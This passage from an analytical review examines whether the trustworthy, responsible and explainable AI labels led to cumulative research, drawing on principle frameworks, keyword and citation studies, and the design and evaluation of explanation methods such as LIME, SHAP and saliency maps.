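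Neither the EU's experts nor NIST prescribes this arithmetic, but anyone who publishes one score per pillar has to do something like it. A reviewer who pooled every experiment on whether "transparency" makes people trust AI would have the same problem, because they would be averaging studies of chatbot disclosures with studies of SHAP plots. Researchers can address this by publishing the result of each check as well as the pillar scores, so that readers can regroup the results under whichever framework they prefer.

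### Can a list guide practice?

In a 2019 article, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt made an influential case against relying on lists of principles. Its comparison of AI with medicine directly challenges frameworks like *AI4People*, which borrowed four of its five principles from medical ethics. Principles work reasonably well in medicine because doctors share the aim of patient health and have a long professional tradition, proven ways of turning principles into decisions, and regulators who can take away their licences. AI developers have nothing comparable. Two companies can both endorse fairness, build systems that conflict with each other's idea of it, and face no consequences.

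The evidence mostly supports Mittelstadt. Only one document in Hagendorff's study had notes on technical application, and those were limited. Corrêa and colleagues found practical tools, such as self-assessment surveys or software for reducing bias, in about 2% of their 200 documents. They also found that 98% of the documents relied on recommendations without legal force. The literature review *Ethics of AI* (2021) cites research that found organisations were still not putting the principles into practice. In 2025, almost six years after the EU guidelines were published, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues wrote that the adoption of trustworthy AI through practical frameworks "is not yet a reality".

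Some researchers have tried to close the gap. *From What to How* (2019) translated the five principles of *AI4People* into more concrete system requirements, following the EU group's approach, and reviewed tools developers could use to meet them. Kowald and colleagues drew on 183 publications to describe ways to evaluate six requirements. They found established metrics for technical matters such as accuracy, but much less for requirements that depend on ethics, law or culture. This is roughly what one would expect from the distinction in *AI and Ethics*. Engineers can measure how often a system fails, but they cannot assess accountability by testing software, because it depends on who has the power to demand answers.

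A possible reply to Mittelstadt is that many of these lists were meant to coordinate policy, not to instruct engineers. In a similar defence of principles from 2022, Elizabeth Seger concedes that they are a poor starting point for design rules and finds their main value in their influence on the culture of AI development. Australia's eight principles are a good example of coordination. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* recounts that a national research agency developed the framework with government departments, and that the federal government and states including New South Wales then adopted it. The paper then uses the principles to design a scorecard for health and safety at work, so they were also of some use to people who wanted a practical tool.

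This is a good defence of documents that governments wrote for one another. Vague wording may even have helped, since countries that define privacy differently can all sign a statement in favour of it, and some of the frameworks later influenced legislation. But the defence doesn't apply to frameworks written for developers to use, including the EU's assessment list and most of the academic ones. Even a successful policy document can leave researchers with no shared definition to build on.

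### Would another framework help?

Papademas and colleagues describe a "saturation" of institutional frameworks on trustworthy AI, but new proposals have kept coming. Kowald and colleagues list six requirements, compared with the EU's seven, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues list four dimensions and ten lessons. Papademas and colleagues propose a scoring method that treats the EU's requirements and their components as a network. It runs PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, to see how trust spreads from one part to another. They hope this will be less subjective than a checklist, and it may be, but somebody still has to decide which parts of the network to connect.

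In *An ontological approach to foster the convergence, interoperability and operationalization of frameworks*, Pileggi (2026) tries to connect the existing lists instead of adding to them. In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary of the things in a subject and the relations between them, which lets a computer answer questions about it. The first version covers Australia's principles and the EU guidelines and has 192 entries. A user can ask which principles the frameworks share, or how each one describes fairness.

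To make this work, Pileggi has to say which items correspond. The ontology links Australia's accountability principle to the EU's accountability requirement as equivalent, and does the same with the two versions of fairness. These links are convenient for searching but risky for comparing results, because software that treats two items as equivalent will ignore any differences between them. Pileggi acknowledges that partial matches can introduce inaccuracies. A weaker link, such as "overlaps with", would be safer where nobody has compared the definitions in detail.

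Pileggi's ontology also competes with earlier ones that other researchers built for the OECD's principles, the requirements of trustworthy AI, risk management, professional roles and robotics. Pileggi has not yet linked the new ontology to any of these, and nobody outside the project has validated it. The field could end up with several incompatible systems for reconciling frameworks.

Another framework could still help if it linked the items on the existing lists to specific measurements. For example, if a medical framework linked fairness to the difference between the share of sick men and the share of sick women that a model misses, two teams could compare their results without agreeing on which pillar fairness belongs to. Version 1.0 of Pileggi's ontology has categories for frameworks, principles, requirements, rights, keywords and use cases, but none for metrics or tests.

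## What do keyword counts and citations show?

The vocabulary of trustworthy AI has spread quickly through AI research since 2016, and some framework papers have thousands of citations, but neither fact is good evidence that research accumulated. An abstract can contain "safety" or "bias" without being about safe or fair AI, and researchers often cite papers they don't use. Studies based on reading the papers are more informative. They mostly find that researchers use the labels without agreeing on what they mean, although explainable AI has a better record than the other areas.

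### Thirteen keywords

In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Probasco, Toney and Curlee of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, counted how often AI papers use the terms in NIST's framework. The title refers to a character in *The Princess Bride* who suspects that another character doesn't know the meaning of a word he keeps using. They worried that policymakers and AI researchers might similarly misunderstand each other's terms.

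They dropped "valid" and "accurate" from NIST's terms, because almost every AI paper aims at accuracy, and added "trust", which left 13 keywords. They then searched the titles and abstracts of 2,324,124 AI papers from 2010 to 2021. At least one keyword appeared in 322,209 of them, or 14%, and since 2016 the number of such papers had grown faster than AI research as a whole. But 88% of these papers contained only one keyword. If researchers had thought of trustworthy AI as a single subject, they might have combined its terms more often.

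A keyword search matches a word regardless of its meaning in context, so Probasco and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each keyword, 650 papers in total.

| Keyword | Papers using it in the sense relevant to trustworthy AI | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | More than half | About a third used AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine |
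| Safety | About half | The other half used AI to make something else safer, such as construction work |
| Security | About a third | About half applied AI to security problems, and eight papers mentioned security in passing |
| Bias | About a third | Nearly two-thirds used it as a technical term |
| Resilience | About two-thirds | The rest used AI to study or improve the resilience of something else, including pigs |

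"Bias" has two technical meanings unrelated to race or gender. In "weights and biases", it refers to some of the numbers a neural network learns during training. An "inductive bias" is an assumption that leads an algorithm to prefer some patterns over others, and no algorithm could learn from examples without one.

The CSET report's summary does not match these results. It describes researchers as evenly split between the technical and discriminatory senses of "bias", but in the body of the report nearly two-thirds of the papers use the technical sense. It also lists security among the words that most papers use in NIST's sense, but in the detailed results only about a third do. A policymaker who read only the summary would overestimate how much research addressed discrimination and the security of AI systems.

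A paper can use a word in the right sense without being about it. Many of the abstracts that fit NIST's definition of reliability only claim that the paper's own method gives reliable results, which adds nothing to knowledge of how to make AI reliable. By contrast, the vast majority of the privacy papers were about protecting data, and most of those on improving privacy discussed the same technique, federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without collecting their data in one place. Most of the accountability papers discussed the concept or its importance without proposing a way to achieve it.

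NIST published its framework in January 2023, and the newest papers in the count are from 2021, so the papers can't have taken any of these words from it. Where the framework and the papers use the same words, NIST probably chose terms that were already common. It took several of its definitions from an existing international standard.

Conferences' calls for papers are better evidence of a label's influence. Among 11 leading AI conferences, "fairness" appeared in none of the calls that Probasco and colleagues checked for 2019, but in seven for 2021 and six for 2023. All six of those 2023 calls grouped fairness with accountability, and four added transparency. A conference on the web and another on information retrieval both invited papers on "Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics". There is no obvious technical reason to group these topics, so the organisers probably took the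 grouping from the FAT* conference or the workshop before it. However, the grouping is only a heading, and researchers can submit papers under it using any definition of fairness.

### Why a growing keyword is not a growing field

Suppose that 1,000 papers use the word "bias" one year, 650 of them in a technical sense and 350 about discrimination. The next year, neural networks become more popular and the technical papers double to 1,300, while the number about discrimination stays the same. The total is now 1,650, so a chart of the keyword would show 65% growth even though research on discrimination had not grown.

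The CSET sample can't correct for this because it covers only the most cited papers from one year, and Probasco and colleagues don't claim that it represents the rest. They also warn that their totals count appearances of a word, not papers about trustworthy AI.

The apparent size of a field also depends on the search terms. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI*, searched the AI sections of two databases for papers since 2015 with words such as "fair", "privacy", "security" and "bias" in their titles or keywords. They found 17,799 articles, which they describe as research on responsible AI. When they searched for the phrase "responsible AI" or "responsible artificial intelligence", they found 380. The second search covered all subjects but only one of the databases, so the ratio of 47 to 1 is rough.

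The choice of search affects which countries seem to lead. China and the United States dominate the larger set, but no Chinese institution is on the smaller set's list of most productive institutions. The larger set probably also includes much unrelated work, because one of the search terms was "discriminat" with any ending. That would match "discriminator", the name of a standard component in one type of image-generating network.

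Most of the larger set concerns privacy and security, which computer scientists studied long before anyone called that work responsible AI. Zhang and colleagues trace the field back to five topics that were already established in 2015, including encryption and computer security. Someone who worked on encryption that year may never have heard of responsible AI. In such cases, a bibliometric study applied the label afterwards, so the label did not attract researchers to the subject.

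Sometimes a new product is enough to explain growth in keyword counts. In *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that mention language models or generative AI together with trust or ethics, and found three from 2019 and 1,434 from 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those years, and the three most cited papers in the collection all have "ChatGPT" in their titles. The number of papers would probably have risen like this whatever people called the research.

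### Do researchers define the labels?

The first test of whether research accumulated is whether papers share definitions, and several teams have read papers to check. They seem to have found little agreement, but each team chose its papers differently, and some of the percentages are weaker evidence than they seem.

Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, read 254 papers from 2020 and 2021 and found only five that set out what responsible AI consists of. Their search was for AI papers that mentioned privacy along with ethics, trust or explanation, and it did not include the word "responsible". Someone writing about protecting medical records has no particular reason to define responsible AI, so the result does not show that 98% of papers on responsible AI fail to define it.

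All five definitions include fairness, accountability and transparency, and four include privacy. So the few definitions of responsible AI mostly use the vocabulary of an older label, FAT, which looks like a modest case of accumulation.

Göllner and colleagues then put fairness and accountability under "ethics", treated transparency as a synonym for explainability, and defined responsible AI as human-centred, trustworthy, ethical, explainable, privacy-preserving and secure. To their knowledge, this was the first unified definition. In the same year, Zhang and colleagues defined responsible AI as "a socio-technical ecosystem" of techniques, developers and practitioners, and gave it 13 principles. Both teams had complained that there was no agreed definition.

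The review by Reyes-Cruz and colleagues, in which five of 12 literature reviews gave no definition, is more relevant to the label because they searched for "responsible" and related words. But 12 is a small number, and the reviews cover subjects such as dentistry, auditing and chatbots for engineering students. A review of AI in dentistry can be useful without a theory of responsibility. The word also had several meanings across the 12 reviews, which is more worrying and is another example of the jingle fallacy. Some authors meant accountability, some meant a company's commitment to society, and others meant that users should handle AI sensibly.

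Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues listed definitions from 18 of the 68 papers in their collection whose abstracts contain some form of the word "trust". They set aside the other 50 because they could not access them or because the papers had a different focus, so 18 out of 68 is not the share of researchers who define their terms. Even the 18 include four papers that, according to the list's notes, have no explicit or formal definition, and a fifth that criticises the phrase "trustworthy AI" because it can make machines seem human.

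Six of the 18 papers build on a model of trust within organisations that Mayer and colleagues published in 1995. In this model, people trust someone who seems to have ability, benevolence and integrity. Cumulative research usually involves reusing and adapting old definitions, and some researchers have adapted this one by adding predictability as a fourth factor. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues see the reliance on this model as a deficiency because it is 30 years old and wasn't designed for AI. One of the six papers makes a better objection, that it's odd to call software benevolent. The model came from management research, so it can't be credited to any of the AI labels.

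Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also call the newer lists of what makes a language model trustworthy "a rebranded set of similar AI ethical principles". This view has some support, since most of the typical items (truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability) would fit easily into the EU guidelines. However, some of the evidence for the rebranding is a map of keywords in which "responsible AI" in 2023 and 2024 leads to "trustworthiness" in 2025. Such a map can show that one term became popular after another, but not that the same people or ideas were behind both. The newer lists also tend to come with benchmarks and evaluation methods, which the older ones mostly lacked, so researchers may have done some new work as well as renaming old principles.

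If anyone had a developed concept of trustworthiness, it would probably appear at FAccT or at AIES, another conference on AI ethics. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, searched the proceedings of both from 2018 onwards and found 241 papers that contain the word "trustworthiness". They had 43 left after removing extended abstracts, literature reviews and papers that called for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it.

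Mehrotra and colleagues sorted the definitions in these 43 papers into seven themes, some of which conflict. Suppose a system for reading X-rays almost never makes mistakes, but nobody can say how it works. A researcher who cares about technical reliability would consider it trustworthy, but one who thinks trust depends on transparency would not. Mayer's model also appears in eight of the papers. In another of the 43, a 2024 sequel to the CSET study, Toney and colleagues found that the terms of trustworthy AI appear with different frequencies in policy documents and research papers.

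Measurement was a bigger problem than definition. Of the 43 papers, 34 reported no explicit way of verifying or validating trustworthiness, either in a controlled study or in real use. Many of those that did measure something measured trust, using questionnaires or the rate at which people followed the system's advice, rather than trustworthiness, which is whether people *should* follow it. The questionnaires are a poor measure of trustworthiness because a confident chatbot that is often wrong could score very well on them.

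The reviewers themselves had some trouble with the concept of trustworthiness. Three of them independently coded a quarter of the papers, and their agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They raised it to 0.91 by discussing their differences and refining the codes. Some initial disagreement is normal in this kind of work, but researchers who cite one of these papers don't usually examine what trustworthiness means in it this carefully.

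### Has explainable AI converged?

Probasco and colleagues observed that explainable AI (XAI) had become a research area, whereas trustworthy AI had not. A larger study, Jacovi's *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023), supports the observation about XAI. Jacovi collected 5,199 XAI papers published up to the end of 2022. According to Jacovi, XAI work had been scattered across fields and terms, but in recent years researchers had converged on keywords that make it much easier to find. Over time, more of the papers had authors from different fields, and citations between fields increased. Medical researchers in XAI mostly cited computer scientists, while computer scientists cited psychologists more than psychologists cited them.

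This is the best bibliometric evidence for consolidation under any of the labels, and it is what one would hope to see if a label had helped separate groups find one another. But Jacovi asserts the convergence on keywords without measuring it, and the way the collection was built makes it hard to check. The first 3,101 papers came from a search for abstracts and titles with at least two of about 20 keywords, such as "explainability" and "saliency". Another 709 came from applying the same filter to those papers' references and citations. Nearly three-quarters of the papers in the collection were therefore included because they use the keywords, so their vocabulary would look fairly uniform even if the field's was not. Jacovi acknowledges that the method favours such papers.

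The same data allow a fairer test. About 1,400 of the papers came from other people's curated lists or from Jacovi's manual selection. If the share of those papers that used the keywords had risen from year to year, that would be good evidence of convergence.

Papers can also share a keyword without defining it the same way. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system works and "interpretability" for what its output means. Probasco and colleagues point out that Amazon's definitions are nearly the reverse. Some researchers treat the two words as synonyms.

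It is hard to say how much the XAI label contributed, because a useful tool and a legal incentive arrived within about two years of it. DARPA launched its XAI programme in 2016, the same year that LIME, one of the most popular explanation methods, came out. The EU's data protection law followed in 2018. Outside computer science, the number of papers jumped in 2016, 2018 and 2021.

Some of the exchange between fields is also thin. In Jacovi's data, one article, "Accountable Algorithms", receives 44% of the citations that XAI computer scientists give to law papers. The percentages for the other law papers are consistent with a total of only 54 citations, which would give that article 24. The automatic sorting of papers into fields also isn't very reliable, since it classifies "The Right to Explanation, Explained", an article about EU law, as economics.

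Citations within computer science are more encouraging. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, is the paper that XAI computer scientists cite most, with 1.4% of their citations to computer science. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, is second with 1.0%. Six of the other eight papers in the top ten are also about specific methods. The remaining two are an argument for more rigorous evaluation and a review of what social scientists know about explanation. None of the ten is a pillar framework. The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues is not in the top ten, but it only became available in October 2019, so it had much less time to gather citations than the LIME paper.

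### What a citation count measures

That survey, by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, had 9,856 citations in the Scopus database as of 18 March 2026, according to the research portal of Tecnalia, the lead author's institute.

The available figures for the method papers are higher but much less reliable. A personal website listed 32,532 citations for Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper in April 2026 and 21,085 for Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME paper in May 2026, but gave neither the database nor the date of the count. Databases differ a lot in what they include, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the Scopus figure for the survey. The method papers are also older than the survey. Dividing each total by the years since the paper first appeared gives roughly 3,700 citations a year for SHAP, 2,100 for LIME and 1,500 for the survey. SHAP is probably ahead of the survey by any measure, but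 differences between databases could explain the smaller gap between LIME and the survey.

Changes in a citation count over time can also mislead. Crossref, an organisation that keeps records of scholarly publications, separates new citations from retrospective ones. New citations come from recently published papers, while retrospective citations fill in missing links between existing papers. If a paper gains 1,000 citations in a year and 300 are retrospective, only 700 come from new research.

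Even if these problems were solved, citation counts would still include perfunctory citations, which the citing paper doesn't depend on. A typical paper on AI in medicine might begin by saying that interest in explainable AI is growing, and cite three surveys as evidence. Deleting those citations wouldn't change the paper's methods or results. Surveys and frameworks are especially convenient to cite this way because a single reference covers the whole subject. Researchers cite method papers in passing too, but they also cite them to credit the inventors of a method they used.

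A hospital researcher who used SHAP on kidney patients, a student who listed it among ten alternatives, and a critic who showed that it can mislead people would each add one to Lundberg and Lee's citation count. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues similarly warn that high citation rates in their own field may indicate popularity rather than intellectual impact. A count can also understate use, since anyone can run SHAP from a software package without citing the paper.

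The survey's 9,856 citations are strong evidence that researchers know it, and a paper with almost no citations after several years has probably not influenced many people. Finding out whether the survey shaped later research would require reading a sample of the papers that cite it and counting how many use its taxonomy or its definition of explainability. A random sample of 200 would be enough to estimate that share to within about seven percentage points.

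## Did explainable AI settle on methods and ways to test them?

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) partly settled on methods. LIME and SHAP became standard tools, and the theory behind SHAP unified several separately developed methods. But researchers have not agreed on how to tell whether an explanation is correct. They have proposed dozens of tests, which often conflict, and most papers still introduce another method.

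### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which score each input's contribution to a prediction. They work for almost any model because they only require changing the inputs and measuring how the prediction changes.

LIME makes many altered copies of an input, such as an email with some of the words deleted, and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a simple formula, with one weight per word, to these predictions. The copies most like the original count the most in the fit. The formula should be roughly right for emails similar to this one, though it may describe the model badly in general.

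Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, tried it on a model that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The model got 94% of new posts right, but according to LIME it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The model had learned a quirk of the dataset and would probably do badly on posts from elsewhere.

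The medical example from the first section shows how SHAP differs from LIME. The model in that example predicted a 10% risk with no information, 30% with only blood pressure, 20% with only age, and 50% with both. LIME would try to match these predictions with a starting value plus one number for blood pressure and another for age. No such formula matches all four, because the two inputs together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. The scores therefore depend on how much weight each prediction gets when the formula is fitted.

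Suppose the complete record has a weight of 1, a record with one item missing has a weight of 1/2, and the empty record has a weight of 1/4. The best formula starts at 5.6% and adds 26.7 points for blood pressure and 16.7 for age. The total is about 49%, but the model predicted 50%. Other weights would give other scores, and nothing in LIME determines which weights are right.

SHAP requires the formula to match the model exactly for the empty and the complete record, so it has to start at 10% and end at 50%. The best formula then adds 25 points for blood pressure and 15 for age, which are the Shapley values from the first section. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up one score per input, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

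1. The scores add up to the model's prediction.
2. A missing input gets a score of zero.
3. If a model changes so that an input contributes more, its score doesn't fall.

LIME's usual weights, which its inventors chose by judgement, can violate the first or third condition.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that six earlier methods, including LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, produce formulas of the same form. This is one of the best examples of cumulative research in XAI because they connected lines of work that had seemed unrelated, explained what was wrong with some of them, and offered a correction.

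The proof leaves open how to remove an input in practice. Most models can't make a prediction if the age is blank, so SHAP fills the gap with ages from other patients and averages the predictions. The common shortcut assumes that inputs are independent. If they aren't, SHAP may run the model on combinations that hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with the blood pressure of a frail 90-year-old.

Another problem with LIME is that it chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same email can give somewhat different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

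### The DARPA programme

Through its explainable AI programme, DARPA wanted models that were easier to explain but still accurate, and explanations that helped people decide when to rely on a model. About a dozen teams took part between 2017 and 2021. Most built both a model and an interface to explain its output, while one studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams aimed to help analysts sort through images and other data, and others to help people supervise autonomous systems. The teams also had to test their explanations on users.

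In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved users' work only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. An explanation that took a lot of effort to understand could make them do worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. The managers also concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user. They had an interest in presenting the programme as a success, which makes these fairly modest conclusions more credible.

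DARPA funded this research under the XAI label, and the label, or at least the money, probably led to some work that would not have happened otherwise. But neither produced the most popular methods. The LIME paper appeared in February 2016, about six months before DARPA announced the programme, and Lundberg and Lee's SHAP built on LIME.

### Early doubts

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers wanted interpretable models for different and sometimes conflicting reasons, and that many simply declared their models interpretable. Lipton also questioned the assumption that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model only adds up its weighted inputs, but a person cannot take in 10,000 weights at once.

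Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed three levels of evaluation. An application-grounded test might measure whether doctors make better diagnoses with an explanation. A human-grounded test gives ordinary people a simplified version of the task. A functionally-grounded test involves no people and uses a substitute measure, such as the length of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such substitutes work best after user studies have confirmed that people can understand that type of model. Researchers widely adopted the three levels, which gave XAI some shared vocabulary for evaluation, but they were much less willing to follow the advice to do user studies first.

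*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) raised a more basic challenge. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to a prediction. A map that highlights a bird's outline looks like a convincing explanation of how a network recognised the bird, but a simple program that finds edges in photographs would highlight the same outline without using any information about the network.

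Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time. The network can then no longer recognize a bird, so its saliency map should change. If the map stays much the same, it can't have depended on what the network learned. A second check compares the original network's map with the map from a network trained on shuffled labels, where a photo of a bird might be labeled "truck". *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods that failed.

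Other researchers adopted the checks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends them to models that locate objects in a picture, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the first check on a new type of image classifier. Passing the checks doesn't prove that a map is right, since a map could change completely and be wrong both before and after.

The checks have also been criticized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested them on images containing both a digit and a shape. One model had learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object the model had to name and produced different maps for a random network, so it passed. The paper concludes that the original results depended partly on the choice of images, and that the checks give no reason to prefer plain backpropagation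 to the guided version.

This exchange is a good example of researchers testing and correcting one another's work, but it did not lead them to retire a method. Guided backpropagation is the obvious candidate, but researchers dispute whether it failed. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that researchers had fixed many of the technical flaws it discusses or developed alternatives. Developing an alternative doesn't remove the original method from use, and it is hard to name any popular explanation method that researchers have discredited and abandoned.

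### How researchers test explanations

Three audits have examined how XAI researchers evaluate their work. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) searched paper titles at 12 major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 361 relevant papers, 312 of which introduced a method. A third of the 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable. 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the subject, so only about 16 of the 312 papers tested a method on the people most likely to need it.

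Examples that look reasonable are weak evidence for an explanation method because an explanation can match what people expect without being faithful to the model. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's logo in the corner of an X-ray, a correct explanation will highlight the logo and look absurd, while one that highlights the lungs will look much better but be wrong. Nauta and colleagues call agreement with people's expectations "coherence" and faithfulness to the model "correctness", two of the 12 properties they think researchers should evaluate. In their sample, 73 papers measured only one of the 12, often coherence.

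Evaluation improved somewhat over time. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell, and quantitative evaluation became slightly more common, but user studies stayed at around 20%. Researchers favoured some tests over others. Nauta and colleagues list 31 papers that removed or added inputs step by step and watched the prediction change, but only five that used the then fairly new randomisation check from Adebayo and colleagues.

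Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) covered far more papers in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a librarian to find 18,254 XAI papers in the Scopus database, then searched titles and abstracts for signs of testing with people. The search matched 253, of which 16 were off topic. They read the remaining 237 and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the original total.

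For the most recent audit, *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. They found that 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, 11% contained a formal definition of explainability or interpretability, and 11% included a user study. But 74% compared their work with existing methods, and 56% reported testing whether their explanations were faithful.

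These figures are based on what papers claim to do, and Moshkovitz and colleagues don't judge the quality of the tests. They checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 70% to 96%. The 77% would still be a large share after correcting a fair number of mistakes, but the two figures of 11% could easily be off by several points.

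The audits seem to disagree about user studies, but they counted different things.

| Audit | Papers | How it identified user studies | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, from 12 conferences | People read the papers | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from the Scopus database | Phrase search of titles and abstracts, then people read the matches | 0.7% |
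| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine-learning conferences | A language model answered a question about each paper | 11% |

The filter that Suh and colleagues used explains much of the gap. It searches abstracts for a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The word "study" isn't on the list, so the filter would miss an abstract that said "we conducted a user study with 40 doctors". It would also miss a paper that described its participants only in the main text. If 110 out of 1,000 papers had user studies but only seven of them used a matching phrase in the abstract, the filter would find 0.7%, while reading every paper would find 11%.

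The two sets of papers also differ because Scopus covers every subject. The larger set probably includes many papers that apply SHAP to medical or financial data without proposing anything new about explanation. There is less reason to include a user study in such papers.

Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search was imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. The tenfold error is hypothetical, because they did not check a sample of the 18,001 excluded papers for studies that the filter had missed. The 0.7% is best read as a minimum, and the paper's title overstates the evidence.

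Of the 237 reviewed papers that mentioned human testing or something like it, 109 did not test their explanations on people. Of the 128 that did, 13 did not report the number of participants. Some studies just asked people whether an explanation was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to run a careful user study. In a survey, 148 people looked at pictures of animals with explanations from three methods and chose the explanations they thought best. The methods' different graphical styles had confused people in a pilot, so the student running the survey had to redraw all the explanations in one format. ProtoPNet won with 1,045 points, against 763 and 643 for the other two methods, but respondents without experience of XAI preferred the runner-up,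 and the winner varied from animal to animal. The survey also measured which explanations people liked, which may not be the ones that best described the network.

### Many names for the same measure

Researchers who skip user studies can choose from many automatic metrics. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) examined 11 surveys of these metrics published between 2021 and 2025, one of which had identified close to 100 metrics. Several papers used the same name for different measures, which psychologists call the jingle fallacy, while others used different names for measures of the same property, which they call the jangle fallacy.

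"Faithfulness" is an example of jingle. Adebayo and colleagues tested it by randomising the model. Another test deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes, and a third retrains the model after deleting them. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so two papers can reach opposite conclusions about whether it is "faithful" without either making a mistake. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the inventors of a method can also make it look good by choosing a metric that suits it.

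Researchers have made several attempts to organize the metrics. Nauta and colleagues sorted those they found into 29 evaluation methods. A 2025 review by Dembinsky and colleagues introduced the VXAI framework, which sorts metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups by how they work. This should help people find related metrics, but the reduction is smaller than it sounds because 362 is the number of publications, not distinct metrics. A researcher still has to choose among 41 groups, and metrics in the same group may give different results.

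Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that anyone who introduces a metric fill in a standard form, the XAI Evaluation Card. The form covers what property the metric measures, which of Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels it belongs to, what it assumes, when it fails, and how someone could get a good score without giving a better explanation. They modelled it on "model cards", which many developers already use to describe AI models.

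Their sample card covers deletion AUC, a popular metric for saliency maps. The test removes pixels in order of their supposed importance, plots the model's confidence, and measures the area under the curve (AUC). According to the card, the result depends on whether the deleted pixels become black, blurred or average in colour. A model may also lose confidence because the damaged picture looks strange, not because the pixels mattered.

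These warnings are useful, but the sample card seems to get the direction of the metric wrong. If an explanation ranks the right pixels first, the model's confidence falls quickly and the area under the curve is small, yet the card describes a high score as good. It may be using a reversed version of the score, but it doesn't state this, and a reader who used the usual definition with the card would rank the methods backwards. The form would benefit from a box stating whether higher or lower scores are better.

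Cards could still make papers easier to compare if journals and conferences required them. Gipiškis and Kurasova concede that cards won't settle whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another. Cards do make such disagreements easier to see.

### Should definitions come first?

Haufe and colleagues argue that XAI has a deeper problem than untidy metrics, because researchers usually design an algorithm before stating what a correct answer would be. The algorithm then becomes the definition of the thing it measures. They cite LIME as an example, saying that its inventors never defined which inputs it *should* highlight.

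Their main example involves inputs that help a model without being related to what it predicts. Suppose a disease depends on how far someone's blood pressure is above normal for their age, and is equally common at every age. A good model would subtract the normal pressure for the person's age from their actual pressure. The average patient, with a pressure of 130 and a normal level of 120, would score 10, as would an older patient with a pressure of 150 and a normal level of 140.

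SHAP compares the older patient with the average. It gives blood pressure a score of +20, because 150 is 20 above average, and age a score of −20. Age is unrelated to the disease, and the model uses it only to interpret the blood pressure, but a doctor who saw these scores might conclude that being older protects people from the disease. Haufe and colleagues call an input like age a suppressor variable, and they report that LIME, SHAP and many other attribution methods assign importance to such variables.

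The usual faithfulness tests don't catch this. Deleting the patient's age makes the model's predictions worse, so the test confirms that age was important. Switching to a simpler model doesn't help either, since the model in this example is just a subtraction.

One can reply that SHAP is right, because the model does use age. Haufe and colleagues accept that attribution methods mostly try to identify the inputs a model uses. They object that people want the scores for other purposes, such as discovering the causes of a disease or checking whether a hiring model discriminates. I think both sides have a point, because the same score of −20 describes the model correctly but is a very poor guide to the disease. This supports stating the purpose of an explanation before testing it.

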